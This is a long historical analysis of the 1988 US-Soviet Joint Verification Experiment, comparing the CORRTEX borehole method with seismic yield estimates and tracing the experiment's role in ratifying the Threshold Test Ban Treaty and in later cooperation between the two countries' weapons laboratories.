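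Very close to an explosion, in the "strong shock" region, the shock is so violent that the properties of the rock hardly matter. A State Department report had offered reassurance that the method depended little on the rock as long as the measurements came from this region. Lamb pointed out that for 150 kt in granite the region ends about 5 metres from the centre, but the measuring window begins at 11 metres. The theory of strong shocks also predicts an exponent of 0.4 for time, whereas the fitted value is 0.475. In January 1989 Garbin, writing at a weapons laboratory, still mistakenly described the cable as well within the strong shock region.

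Using the formula in Kazakhstan meant assuming that Soviet rock would behave like the rock in the American data. A similar assumption about the mantle had made the seismic estimates too high. Nobody could drill into the mantle to check that assumption, but visitors could test this one by taking samples from the hole. Even in Nevada, the constants were not completely settled, and one group's values had changed enough over the years to alter its yield estimates by tens of percent.

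Analysts could also interpret the same curve in other ways. They could compare it with the curve from an earlier explosion of known yield in the same rock, although it was sometimes hard to tell whether two rocks were similar enough. They could also measure the rock's properties and calculate how a shock should move through it. One simplified calculation of this kind, using the speed of rock particles 8 metres from an explosion of about 10.4 kt, gave a yield of 10.3 kt. Data from 13.5 metres, well outside the window for the Los Alamos formula, gave 7.9 kt.

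### How accurate was it, and was it "direct"?

The State Department said that CORRTEX yields agreed with radiochemical yields to within 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence, for explosions above 50 kt in the kinds of rock tested in Nevada. By the formula, a 15 percent error in yield corresponds to an error of only about 40 centimetres in the radius at 1 millisecond. The department expected an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, so a 150 kt explosion there should give an estimate between about 115 and 195 kt.

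According to van der Vink and Paine, the Reagan administration based its prediction for Soviet sites on four Nevada trials with the cable in a satellite hole. The Americans had slightly more experience than this suggests. Scientists had used CORRTEX in about 100 tests with the cable in the same shaft as the device, and they had SLIFER data from satellite holes in several dozen others. Still, none of those tests was in the Soviet Union, and Lamb knew of no systematic review of the method's accuracy. Some scientists familiar with the method thought the uncertainty could be somewhat larger than 1.3.

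Garbin thought the hydrodynamic method appeared to measure individual American tests better than seismology did, and without extensive calibration. His view is useful because Sandia had run its own seismic network around the Nevada site for more than 25 years. Even with a large collection of past explosions to compare against, Sandia's seismic estimates had a standard deviation of a factor of about 1.16, or roughly 1.34 at 95 percent confidence. If the State Department's figure of 15 percent for CORRTEX was right, CORRTEX was considerably better.

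In congressional hearings, several administration witnesses went further and called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, in contrast to seismology. One said it eliminated systematic error. Lamb rejected both claims. He argued that in every method, the explosion produces a signal that passes through rock and is detected by an instrument. The useful questions are how well scientists understand each step and how large the errors are. Van der Vink and Paine also call "direct" misleading, since both methods infer yield from the motion of the ground.

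The witnesses were right that ten metres of rock that a visitor can sample leaves less uncertainty than thousands of kilometres that nobody can. But local features that hardly affect a distant seismic station, such as a layer of denser rock just above the device, can slow the part of the shock that travels up the cable. Lamb concluded that the two methods complement each other because they are vulnerable to different errors. On this view, CORRTEX could be most useful for calibrating seismology with one or a few explosions, whereas the administration wanted it as a routine measurement.

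### What the host had to allow

The formula assumes that the shock spreads as a sphere. A long canister can make it start out as a cylinder, so the cable senses only part of the energy for most of the measuring window. Van der Vink and Paine report that placing a device at one end of its canister can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four, and that differences in the materials inside can cause errors of 20 to 30 percent. These effects are much larger than the margin of error claimed for CORRTEX. A country measuring its own test can correct for them because it knows the arrangement, which a visitor does not know.

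The host therefore has to accept limits on how it sets up the test. The Office of Technology Assessment lists possible restrictions on canister length, shaft width, fill material and the placement of other cables. The visitors would need to watch the crew lower the device and fill the shaft, and to confirm its depth. In a tunnel test, energy can travel along open passages and reach the cable before the shock does, so the visitors might need several cables. American weapons laboratories judged the restrictions manageable for the tests planned over the next several years.

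The visitors also need information about the rock, including its composition, density, porosity and water content, and the speed of sound in it. They can learn some of this from material removed from the satellite hole, but the walls of the main shaft and any nearby exploratory holes would provide better evidence. The two governments' 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions, still unratified, already provided for similar measures when a group of industrial explosions had a planned total above 150 kt.

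Drilling the holes and installing the equipment typically took eight to ten weeks. The visitors would have to be on site throughout, which would give them time to observe how the host prepared a weapon test. Garbin called the hydrodynamic method "very intrusive", whereas seismic monitoring from abroad did not expose these preparations. The US government nevertheless concluded that it could accept Soviet personnel in Nevada without seriously harming security or its testing programme.

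### Equipment that did not record the weapon

The measuring equipment could leak some of the host's secrets. The electromagnetic pulse from an explosion carries detailed information about the device's design and performance, and a long metal cable a few metres away will tend to pick it up. Blocking the pulse completely would leave CORRTEX without the signal it needs to mark time zero.

The American designers built the recorder to avoid measuring sensitive information about the device. The yield calculation requires only the arrival time of the electromagnetic pulse and the travel times of the recorder's own signals, not the shape of the pulse, which carries the sensitive information. The sampling rate probably also helps, because CORRTEX measured the cable at most once every 10 microseconds, and the device reaches its extreme temperature in about one microsecond.

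A host would also want assurance about equipment the other side had built. Lamb noted that the United States could insist on the same kind of design for any Soviet equipment used in Nevada. The two countries could also require each other to keep their recorders in Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block electromagnetic signals. Visitors had to examine the outside of the canister to check that it met the agreed limits. This was acceptable for most weapons, but with experimental weapons designed to direct their energy in a beam, the canister's exterior alone could reveal sensitive design information, so the inspection would need special procedures.

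## What did each side do and measure at the other's test site?

The experiment took almost exactly a year, from the agreement to resume test talks in September 1987 to the second explosion in September 1988. The two sides spent much of that time deciding who could enter each site, who would drill, and how to keep the visitors from learning anything beyond the yield. The measurements that later became public agreed to roughly within the methods' stated errors. But the American cable system put the American explosion above the treaty limit, and the US government refused to release the Soviet yields.

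### From Geneva to Moscow

On 17 September 1987 the two governments agreed to resume negotiations on testing. According to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1988 paper for an American Association for the Advancement of Science colloquium, they would first look for better ways to verify the 150 kt limit, so that the United States could ratify the treaty. They would then negotiate further limits, with the ultimate aim of ending all testing.

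In these talks, Moscow wanted a ban on tests of every size, while the Reagan administration intended to keep testing, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests*. The Soviets also maintained that distant seismic stations were good enough for verification, while the Americans insisted on using CORRTEX, the cable method, at every Soviet test above 50 kt. At the Washington summit that December, the two sides agreed to try the methods on real explosions, and Shultz and Shevardnadze issued a joint statement on 9 December.

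The two governments had different ideas of what the experiment was for. The White House hoped it would give Moscow the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988), an aim closer to a sales demonstration than to a neutral comparison of methods. The Soviet government had agreed to reconsider its opposition to on-site measurement if the method proved "non-intrusive", which the *Los Angeles Times* explained as revealing a bomb's power without revealing how it was built.

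Troy Wade, the senior Energy Department official for nuclear weapons, took part in the negotiations. In an oral history interview (Wade, 2007, *Interview with Troy Ernest Wade II, June 16, 2004*), he traced the experiment back to the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions. Under the procedure he remembered from that treaty, a visiting team would send two complete sets of its measuring equipment. The host could take everything apart to inspect it, and would then choose which set the visitors could use. A visitor who hid a spying device in one set could not know whether that set would be chosen. The United States spent heavily on the equipment and procedures, but the two countries never put them into practice.

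### The visit of January 1988

Nick Aquilina managed the Energy Department's Nevada office, which ran the test site. In an interview for the same project (Aquilina, 2007, *Interview with Nick Aquilina*), he said he first learned very early in 1988 that a Soviet delegation was coming. Thirty to forty people arrived in the last week of January, which was Super Bowl week, and he had to plead with a crowded Las Vegas casino hotel for rooms.

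Wade had flown to New York to meet them. Many had been travelling for twenty hours and still had a five-hour flight to go. On the way to Las Vegas, he asked Igor Palenykh, who led the Soviet delegation to the Geneva talks, to stick to the importance of the occasion when they spoke to the press. As Wade remembered it, Palenykh then told reporters, in effect, that his side did not want to be there, did not trust the United States and did not believe the measurements could be made.

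The two sides used the visit to settle where the visitors would sleep, eat and work, and how they could protect their equipment. Aquilina recalled a limit of 45 visitors at any one time, which matches the number of Soviet personnel in Nevada that August. Each country could rotate people in and out, so it submitted a list of a few hundred names for the coming months. The other country could strike off anyone it objected to, though Aquilina said this did not happen very often. The host paid the visitors' expenses.

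The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the first explosion was to have a yield between 100 and 150 kt. That range suited the dispute because it lay just below the limit, where an error would matter most. It was also well above 50 kt, the lowest yield covered by the State Department's claims for CORRTEX. Soviet and American crews had been preparing together in Nevada since April, well before the ministers signed the formal agreement in Moscow on 30 May.

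### A straight hole in Kazakhstan

The American method required a satellite hole parallel to the one that held the Soviet device. Soviet officials said they could not drill a hole straight enough. The Americans did not believe them and told them to drill it anyway. Wade could not see how a country with so many natural resources and drilling rigs could have this difficulty. When drillers and geologists from Nevada came to inspect the hole, it was not straight, and the Soviets reminded them that they had warned of this.

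Charles McWilliam, who was acting director of the Nevada Test Site for part of the experiment, followed the drilling through almost daily reports. In McWilliam (2007), *Interview with Charles McWilliam, January 11, 2005*, he said the Soviet crews had made several attempts. He thought they lacked experience more than equipment.

The Americans then offered to drill the hole themselves. Wade expected this to end the experiment, since a foreign crew with its own rig would be far more intrusive than a few scientists with a recorder, but the Soviets accepted. By his account, about five C-5 transport aircraft carried the rig, pipe, bits and drilling mud from Nevada to Helsinki, where Soviet pilots and navigators joined them for the rest of the journey. He believed they were the first American military aircraft allowed into the central Soviet Union. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies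 reports that someone living near the test site saw a C-5 land and asked whether this was war. Wade put the cost of the hole at about $12 million, all from his department's budget.

The American crew had trouble too. The rock was harder than the Soviets had led them to expect, and it burned up drill bits "right and left", as McWilliam put it. The Energy Department sent diamond-tipped core barrels, which workers had to cut in half to fit into the aircraft, but these did not work as well as planned. McWilliam suspected that the Soviets had misdescribed the rock through ignorance or a bad translation, not to deceive. Translation was a constant problem because the subject was so technical. He counted perhaps two really good interpreters on the American side and one on the Soviet side.

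Sources disagree about how far the hole was from the device. Wade remembered 30 metres and Aquilina 31, but van der Vink and Paine describe a CORRTEX hole as about ten metres away. Ten metres fits the physics much better, because the Los Alamos formula stops working about 24 metres from a 150 kt explosion. The two officials may have been thinking of feet, since 31 feet is about nine and a half metres.

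### Seals, agents and flags

In Nevada, the Soviet team feared that the Americans would sabotage its work. Its technical leader, Viktor Mikhailov, was under pressure from Moscow and from the intelligence officials around him. McWilliam worried about Mikhailov's health because he had very high blood pressure and smoked heavily. He tried to persuade Mikhailov that the Americans had no reason to sabotage the work, because a failure by either side would be a failure for both.

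The two men met at three o'clock every day to sort out problems. One problem arose when somebody broke the security seal on a room where the Soviets stored equipment and which Americans were not supposed to enter. Alex Shmatov, a member of the delegation who had been acting as though he were in charge, reported this directly to Moscow without raising it at the daily meeting, and the complaint came back to Nevada through diplomatic channels. McWilliam scolded him for it in front of the group. Shmatov stopped sitting at the negotiating table, and Mikhailov ran the Soviet side from then on. The broken seal was a minor matter, but it could easily have escalated because the Soviet team already expected sabotage.

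Both countries sent intelligence officers. Wade said the Americans knew there were KGB agents in the Soviet delegation, and that "we had appropriate people in our delegation". One evening the Americans took the Soviet delegation to see the magicians Siegfried and Roy, and afterwards everyone posed on stage with the white tigers. Wade could pick out two KGB men in the photograph because they had tried to hide their faces.

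The teams learned about each other's scientists despite the controls on equipment. According to Wade, the two sides had agreed to draw their teams from the ordinary ranks of their testing programmes. The Americans did so, but the Soviets sent their best people. American intelligence had known very little about the scientists in the closed Soviet laboratories, and meeting Mikhailov convinced the Americans that their rivals were better than they had thought. By this account, the Soviets met only average American scientists, so they were less likely to make the same discovery about the Americans.

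Some of the tension came from the workers at the site, many of whom had spent their careers preparing for a war with the people now eating in their cafeteria. Before the January visit, managers told the drillers to tidy their yard. The drillers painted the rusty drill bits red, white and blue on their own initiative. Later the Americans in Kazakhstan raised the US flag over the Soviet test site, and the Soviets asked to do the same in Nevada. McWilliam had to find a tape of the Soviet anthem and organise the ceremony. He remembered it as the moment when he felt, emotionally, whom he was dealing with. Aquilina was furious with the American official who had started it. (The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies dates its photograph of the Soviet flag in Nevada to January 1988. McWilliam thought the ceremony was later, because there was no snow on the ground.)

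### Kearsarge, 17 August

The Nevada explosion was code-named Kearsarge. Three weeks later the *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured it at around 155 to 163 kt, above the 150 kt limit. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Americans had put cables in both the satellite hole and the hole containing the device, and the two figures presumably correspond to the two holes.

The State Department declared the explosion "in conformity" with the limit. C. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, said that the yield was clearly below the threshold and that neither government had a problem with it. On 15 September the Soviet news agency TASS published a dispatch headlined "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". TASS wrote that the system Washington favoured had shown the United States breaking the treaty, while the distant Soviet seismic stations that American specialists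 dismissed as unreliable had measured 140 kt, "as planned".

The readings are consistent with each other. Suppose the true yield was 140 kt and CORRTEX had the claimed uncertainty factor of 1.3. Then 95 percent of its readings would fall between about 108 and 182 kt, a range that easily includes both American figures. About three readings in ten would be above the 150 kt limit, and about one in eight would be 163 kt or more. Van der Vink and Paine note that CORRTEX would have met its claimed accuracy even if the explosion had been well under the limit. A reading of 163 kt is within a factor of 1.3 of any true yield down to about 125 kt.

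By the same arithmetic, the readings alone could not show that Kearsarge was legal. A true yield of 160 kt would fit all three if the Soviet seismic estimate was also good to a factor of 1.3. Robinson could be confident because the Americans had built the device and had other ways to determine its yield. The Soviet Union had likewise known the yields of its own tests for years, while foreign measurements had put some of them over the limit. By the standard that the director of the US arms control agency had used in June to judge Soviet tests, the CORRTEX readings would have made the United States a likely violator too.

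The Soviet reading of 140 kt was also weaker evidence of seismology's accuracy than TASS implied. The United States had announced the yields of some of its Nevada tests, so Soviet seismologists could calibrate against known explosions, while the Americans mostly lacked such data for Kazakhstan. The words "as planned" also suggest that the Soviet analysts might have known the planned yield before they made their estimate, in which case it was not a blind test.

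The two CORRTEX figures differ by only 5 percent, which by the Los Alamos formula corresponds to a difference of about 13 centimetres in the radius of the shock front after a millisecond. This agreement is good evidence that the electronics worked and that the crew had surveyed the holes accurately, but much weaker evidence that the formula was right. If the rock at Kearsarge made the shock travel faster than the formula assumes, both figures would be too high by a similar amount. Van der Vink and Paine give no reading from the Soviet team's own equipment in the borehole, which would have been a useful third figure.

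Ordinary testing continued between the two joint explosions, and the United States set off another weapon in Nevada thirteen days after Kearsarge. Two Soviet scientists were still at the site but had no part in monitoring the test, according to the Associated Press in *Nuclear Weapons Test Held in Nevada Desert*. The Energy Department said only that the yield was below 150 kt. By then American scientists were in the Soviet Union for the second half of the experiment.

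### Shagan, 14 September

The second explosion was at Shagan River, where most of the disputed Soviet tests had taken place. On the same day, the White House announced that the two experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX" and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The two sides could hardly have compared and discussed their results within a day, so the claim about effectiveness probably reflected the US negotiating position more than the data from Kazakhstan.

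In 1989 Sykes and the seismologist Göran Ekström published a yield estimate of 113 kt based on seismic waves, close to the figures from the on-site measurements. This comparison mattered most for the old dispute because it checked a distant seismic estimate against close measurements at a Soviet site. Their stated uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at 68 percent confidence, or 88 to 145 kt, and a factor of 1.62 at 95 percent confidence, or 70 to 183 kt.

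The seismic estimate was therefore closer to the on-site figure than one could expect from a single explosion. If the on-site figure had been 90 or 140 kt, the seismic estimate would still have been within its stated error. The wider range also includes yields well above the limit, so this estimate alone could not have proved that the Soviet Union had complied.

Other seismologists estimated a similar yield from different waves. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used data from four stations within 750 kilometres of the test. The P wave moved the ground at up to three quarters of a centimetre per second at about 160 kilometres, and the motion was roughly 70 times weaker at 740 kilometres. The seismologists estimated the yield from Lg waves, which gave a magnitude of 5.97. They converted this to 118 kt using the relation between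 Lg magnitude and yield from the Nevada site.

Lg waves stay above the hot mantle that distorted the P-wave estimates, so a formula from one site, such as the Nevada relation, is more likely to work at the other. We can't tell from one explosion how much of the agreement was luck, but the result is what we would expect if the seismologists' explanation of the bias is right.

The explosion, which American scientists attended, also provided a check on the correction the US government had adopted in 1977. Sykes's formula for Shagan River gives a P-wave magnitude of about 6.1 for an explosion of 113 kt. From that magnitude, an analyst who corrected for a site bias of 0.35 would estimate 113 kt, while one who used the official correction of 0.2 would estimate about 175 kt and might well have added the test to the list of likely violations.

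Recovering the drill rig took longer than anyone expected. American staff stayed at the test site for six weeks after the explosion, waiting for a decision on how to remove their equipment. The decision came two weeks after they went home. Soviet officials let most of the equipment go by train but would not risk sending the rig that way, as it was worth about a million dollars. McWilliam returned to help fly it to Vladivostok, then drove with it over mountain roads to the port of Nakhodka, where it waited for an American ship.

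### How much can two explosions show?

Two explosions are enough to expose a large error. The Shagan results would probably have shown it if the American formula had failed completely in Soviet rock, or if the seismologists had been wrong about the bias by a factor of three. The experiment also proved that crews could install the equipment at a rival's test site and get usable data, which nobody could have established without trying it.

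Two tests are not nearly enough to measure a method's accuracy. An uncertainty factor of 1.3 describes how widely many readings scatter, which is hard to estimate from two. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a standard deviation calculated from two results has a 95 percent confidence interval from less than half the calculated value to about 32 times that value. Two close agreements could come from an excellent method or, by chance, from a mediocre one. Aquilina recalled that CORRTEX was accurate to within 5 or 10 percent, but he cannot have been relying on these two tests alone.

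Two explosions were a small sample, and they were less informative because they took place at different sites. Each site has its own bias, and a single comparison at each cannot separate that bias from random error.

A short calculation shows what more tests would add. Suppose the random error of a seismic estimate has an uncertainty factor K, and seismologists calibrate the site with n explosions whose yields they know exactly. Averaging reduces the random error in the calibration, but the next estimate still has its full random error. The combined factor is

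F = K^√(1 + 1/n).

If K is 1.3, one calibration explosion gives a factor of about 1.45. Six give about 1.33, and further explosions can never bring it below 1.3. (This assumes that the bias is the same everywhere on the site, which Sykes later found was not quite true at Shagan River.)

The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests as part of ratifying the treaties, according to van der Vink and Paine, and the joint explosion provided a sixth. Critics had feared that Moscow would understate the yields it declared, but the Americans had measured the sixth themselves with CORRTEX. They could calibrate their seismic formula with the five declared yields, use it to estimate the yield of the joint explosion, and compare the estimate with their CORRTEX measurement. If each method had an independent random error of a factor of 1.3, the comparison could miss a small understatement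 shared by all five declared yields, but would expose one larger than a factor of about 1.5. The joint explosion was therefore more useful as a check on the declared yields than as a separate test of accuracy.

Outside seismologists had to wait for other data. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989) estimated the yields of Shagan River explosions from 1965 to 1988, a much larger sample than the joint experiment provided. After Soviet scientists published some old yields in 1989, Ringdal (1989) compared them with the Lg waves recorded at NORSAR, a seismic array in Norway. Van der Vink and Paine plot the four more recent explosions that had both a yield and an Lg measurement. All four seismic measurements were within the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX, even though the waves were weak by the time they reached Norway. Four explosions are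 a small sample, but they were all at the same test site.

Both governments wanted the measurements to succeed, and each knew which explosion the other would measure, so the experiment did not test the methods against a host trying to deceive the visitors.

### The data Washington kept secret

The plot could have had ten points, but the US government refused to publish the yields it had for the joint explosion at Shagan and the five earlier tests. In 1988 the Philadelphia chapter of the Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Energy Department under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Energy*, the federal judge, Gawthrop (1991), described their request as covering data on past explosions by both countries.

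There is evidence that Moscow did not object to releasing the data from the joint experiment, which weakens the obvious explanation for the secrecy, a promise to the Soviets. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council testified about remarks made in July 1989 by Viktor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Karpov said that the Soviet delegation had suggested publishing the data and the American delegation had refused. He also thought that an American release would not breach Soviet expectations of confidentiality. The former US ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed on release. Van der Vink and Paine point out that, consistent with his statement, the United States may have been the side that withheld agreement. Their account is partisan, since Paine worked for one of the plaintiffs, but they cite the court record.

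The Energy Department argued that the law did not require it to negotiate with a foreign government for permission to release documents. The judge agreed, but added that no negotiation was needed if the Soviet Union had already said it was willing to allow the release. The department called the plaintiffs' evidence of Soviet consent hearsay, and said it could not disclose what it knew itself because that would reveal confidential diplomatic exchanges. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

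## Did the experiment settle the dispute and bring the treaty into force?

The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, a little over two years after the second joint explosion. By then the US government had stopped calling Soviet violations "likely". The experiment contributed to both, but its effect is hard to isolate because negotiators needed another 20 months to finish the verification rules, and relations between the two countries changed greatly in that time.

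### The 1990 protocol

President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol in Washington on 1 June 1990. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) sets out its main terms. If one country planned a test above 35 kt, the other could send inspectors to examine the site and its rock. For tests above 50 kt, the inspecting country could also measure the shock wave from a borehole and record the explosion at seismic stations inside the testing country.

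The negotiators put both figures far below the 150 kt limit to make it harder to disguise a large test as a small one. An explosion in a big underground cavity sends out much weaker seismic waves than one packed tightly in rock. Without inspectors, a country could hide a 300 kt test by making it look like 150 kt. Under the protocol, it would have to make the test look like 35 kt, because any test declared above that would bring inspectors who could find the cavity. The committee estimated that digging a suitable cavity in secret would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. No witness from the executive branch expected the Soviet Union to try.

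The protocol also addressed a Soviet objection to CORRTEX. Soviet officials had argued that visitors could not rely on a borehole measurement if the host was cheating, because they depended on the host for information about the rock and the placement of the device. In his 1987 talk *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran said that without good information, the uncertainty could be a factor of two or more. The protocol listed the data a host had to supply and defined a "standard" test that CORRTEX could measure reliably.

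Other rules protected the host's secrets by requiring "anti-intrusiveness devices", which stopped a visitor's cable from picking up classified information about the weapon. Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet technical leader in Nevada, had shown why a host might want them. In 1988 he shipped in two oscilloscopes that could record a weapon's classified performance, although the experiment's rules did not allow them. Don Eilers of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who had worked on CORRTEX since 1975, thought Mikhailov only wanted to show off Soviet technology. Eilers told the story in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round-table discussion among laboratory staff published in Los Alamos Science.

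### Ratification, and three monitored tests

The Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990. Bush signed the instruments of ratification on 8 December and said he hoped for "even more important advances in arms control" (Bush 1990). But his administration had already told the Senate that it would not consider any further limits on testing until after a period of implementation, whose length it did not specify.

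The United States had spent years demanding the right to use CORRTEX at Soviet tests, but it never used that right under the treaty. The Soviet Union conducted its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect. In June 1991 Gorbachev announced two more tests at Semipalatinsk, and Washington promptly said it would monitor them, according to a history of the US inspection agency hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Kazakhstan closed the site that August, and neither test took place.

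Soviet teams did monitor American tests. Their equipment included tons of cable and metal tubing, and American officials inspected every item before it went on to Nevada. Eilers said the two countries applied the treaty to three US tests. One was Junction in 1992, where the monitoring team, by then Russian, measured the shock wave from a borehole.

The two countries used the verification rules, which had taken years to negotiate, for less than two years before both stopped testing. Gorbachev declared a moratorium in October 1991. A year later Congress imposed a nine-month halt on US testing over the Bush administration's objections, and President Clinton extended it in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*.

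### From "likely" violations to "past evidence"

By the late 1980s the two governments had repeatedly accused each other of cheating. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, recalled about 160 such claims on file in Geneva. In its first report to Congress on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Van der Vink and Paine point out that this wording leaves open the possibility that Americans had misread the evidence.

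In September the Senate committee was more definite. Using the government's then-current estimates of Soviet yields, it ruled out any major violation of the limit since 1976. It thought the pattern of tests was consistent with either full compliance or a few slight violations, and doubted that slight violations would have had a military purpose.

The committee gave three reasons why the estimates of Soviet yields had fallen. American experts had learned more about the geology of the test sites, developed new methods of analysis, and calibrated their seismic estimates with on-site measurements. The joint explosion at Shagan was the only Soviet test that Americans had measured on site, so the third reason must refer to the experiment. The committee did not say how much each reason had contributed to the fall.

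The US figures for Shagan are secret, but a rough calculation with published figures shows how a single measured explosion could change the yield estimates for the disputed tests. The on-site measurement was close to 113 kt, whereas the government's 1977 correction for site bias would have given about 175 kt, too high by a factor of 1.55. The same correction gave about 230 kt for the largest disputed tests. Dividing that by 1.55 gives about 150 kt, the legal limit.

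That result depends heavily on the on-site figure. If it had been 130 kt for an explosion of the same magnitude, the same scaling would have put the largest tests at about 170 kt. This is one reason the committee could dismiss large violations but not small ones. Even with the new protocol, it expected that the Soviet Union could test slightly above the limit without the United States being certain of it.

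The Office of Technology Assessment had reached much the same view of Soviet compliance in May 1988, before either joint explosion. By 1990, the executive branch had moved towards that view, and the intelligence committee had endorsed most of it.

### Did trust bring ratification?

Participants tend to credit the personal contact. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the Soviet weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, remembered an American at Semipalatinsk telling him that he had imagined Soviet people quite differently and could no longer imagine the two countries starting a war. Mikhailov told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that the job would be harder now that he could "place faces at those targets".

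The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies writes that the confidence built at the two sites made ratification possible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, makes the stronger claim that the experiment's success "led to the ratification".

The Senate committee's findings contain little sign of this trust. The committee warned that Soviet intelligence would try to exploit the inspections, and complained that nobody had finished a full assessment of the risks. It wanted any change to the essential monitoring and security rules to require the Senate's consent. The senators seem to have accepted the treaty because they thought the rules were strict enough, regardless of how the scientists now felt about each other.

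The experiment could have helped with those rules in a more ordinary way, by showing that the two sides' data agreed. Before the Nevada explosion, scientists worried that their measurements and models of the rock would differ too much for the two sides to agree on a yield. In July 1988 they compared their first results on how shock waves travelled through the rock and found close agreement. A few weeks after the explosion they exchanged their borehole data, which Eilers said also agreed well, as did the data from Shagan. After this it was harder for either government to argue that the method would not work at a foreign site.

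The same collaboration produced the anti-intrusiveness devices, which specialists from three American weapons laboratories and two government agencies worked on with Soviet colleagues after the explosions. Good working relationships presumably made this easier, but the devices meant that a host no longer had to trust its visitors. The experiment may have helped ratification partly by reducing the trust the treaty required.

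### The laboratories after the treaty

Participants' claim that the experiment led to later cooperation is better supported. In the mess hall in Nevada, Vadim Simonenko of Chelyabinsk-70 tried to interest Hecker in joint underground explosions for pure science. Soviet scientists made similar proposals in Geneva. In August 1990, Avrorin received American scientists in his closed city and gave them a list of 13 possible topics for joint work. That October, after three days of talks on anti-intrusiveness devices, Mikhailov took the American delegation to Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb.

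For three years these offers produced no joint programme. In 1989 Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 proposed one in a letter to Max Fowler, a Los Alamos physicist, who took it home but had no way to respond. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and the US government began to worry that Russian weapons scientists would take their knowledge to other countries. In December 1991 Hecker proposed to the US energy secretary that the laboratories work together. The laboratory directors exchanged visits in February 1992, and Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first contracts in October. A joint programme to protect nuclear materials began in 1994 with $2 million and one Russian institute and had grown to $45 million and eight institutes by 1996.

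Wade, who had helped negotiate the experiment for the Energy Department, thought this work would have been "a lot more difficult" without the trust and contacts formed in 1988. That is plausible, especially since Mikhailov became Russia's minister for atomic energy in 1992. But some of the friendships predated the experiment. Fowler and Pavlovskii met at a conference in Siberia in 1982, having followed each other's work for 17 years. Avrorin first met American colleagues at a conference in Kiev in 1987, and a Russian friend told one of them that Avrorin would not have been allowed to attend six months earlier. The contacts from the experiment probably helped the laboratories move quickly in 1992, but it took the Soviet collapse to persuade Washington to agree.

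*Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes one later project that returned to the subject of testing. The two countries met in October 1998 at Snezhinsk, formerly Chelyabinsk-70, to practise on-site inspections for a complete test ban.

### Was CORRTEX a diversion?

Van der Vink and Paine attribute the delay to politics. They argue that seismology was already adequate, but several US administrations did not want to stop testing. CORRTEX cannot detect secret explosions, so it would have been useless for policing a complete ban, and the years spent on it took time away from negotiating one.

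Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post covering nuclear forces and arms control. On 5 September 1988, nine days before the Shagan explosion, he wrote in *Defense News* that some officials who wanted to slow progress towards a test ban saw the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues". They reasoned that spending more time on techniques irrelevant to a complete ban would make it easier to "stave off demands" for one. In October, *Scientific American* reported similar private remarks by White House officials.

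Gaffney's article argued that a test ban would harm American security, so he was not inventing a disreputable motive for his opponents. But he was describing only some people in the government. Hecker remembered that Reagan wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty before leaving office.

The administration's treatment of seismology also supports the charge. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 US seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seemed willing. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing data from such stations with CORRTEX would serve "no practical purpose". This is hard to reconcile with wanting the most accurate measurement available.

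Another of their examples fits less well. In 1979 the United States offered to install a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, then backed out after Moscow had accepted. But President Carter wanted a complete ban, and his administration backed out because of the export controls he had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The Senate committee, under a Democratic chairman, judged borehole measurements generally more accurate than seismology and thought seismic stations inside the Soviet Union might add only a little. Using both methods would also force a cheat to fool two independent measurements. The committee thought the US government should negotiate stricter rules because it could not tell whether Moscow had broken the limit. These are good arguments for adding CORRTEX, but they do not show that it was worth waiting for. The committee also reported that American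 experts could see no reason for Moscow to want the minor violations that the remaining uncertainty allowed.

Calling CORRTEX a diversion is also questionable because it is unclear how close a complete ban was. The Soviet Union stopped testing from August 1985 to February 1987 and invited the United States to join it. The Reagan administration refused, and it would probably have refused a permanent ban with or without CORRTEX. The technique could still have delayed pressure from Congress, which halted testing in 1992, but Van der Vink and Paine do not show how much sooner Congress would have acted without it.

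Moscow had its own reasons to agree. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after the moratorium drew no response, the negotiators mainly wanted to avoid offending Washington while the two countries discussed larger cuts in strategic and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine also suspect that Soviet weapons scientists welcomed CORRTEX as a way to resist domestic pressure to stop testing. Simonenko's proposal for more underground explosions is consistent with that.

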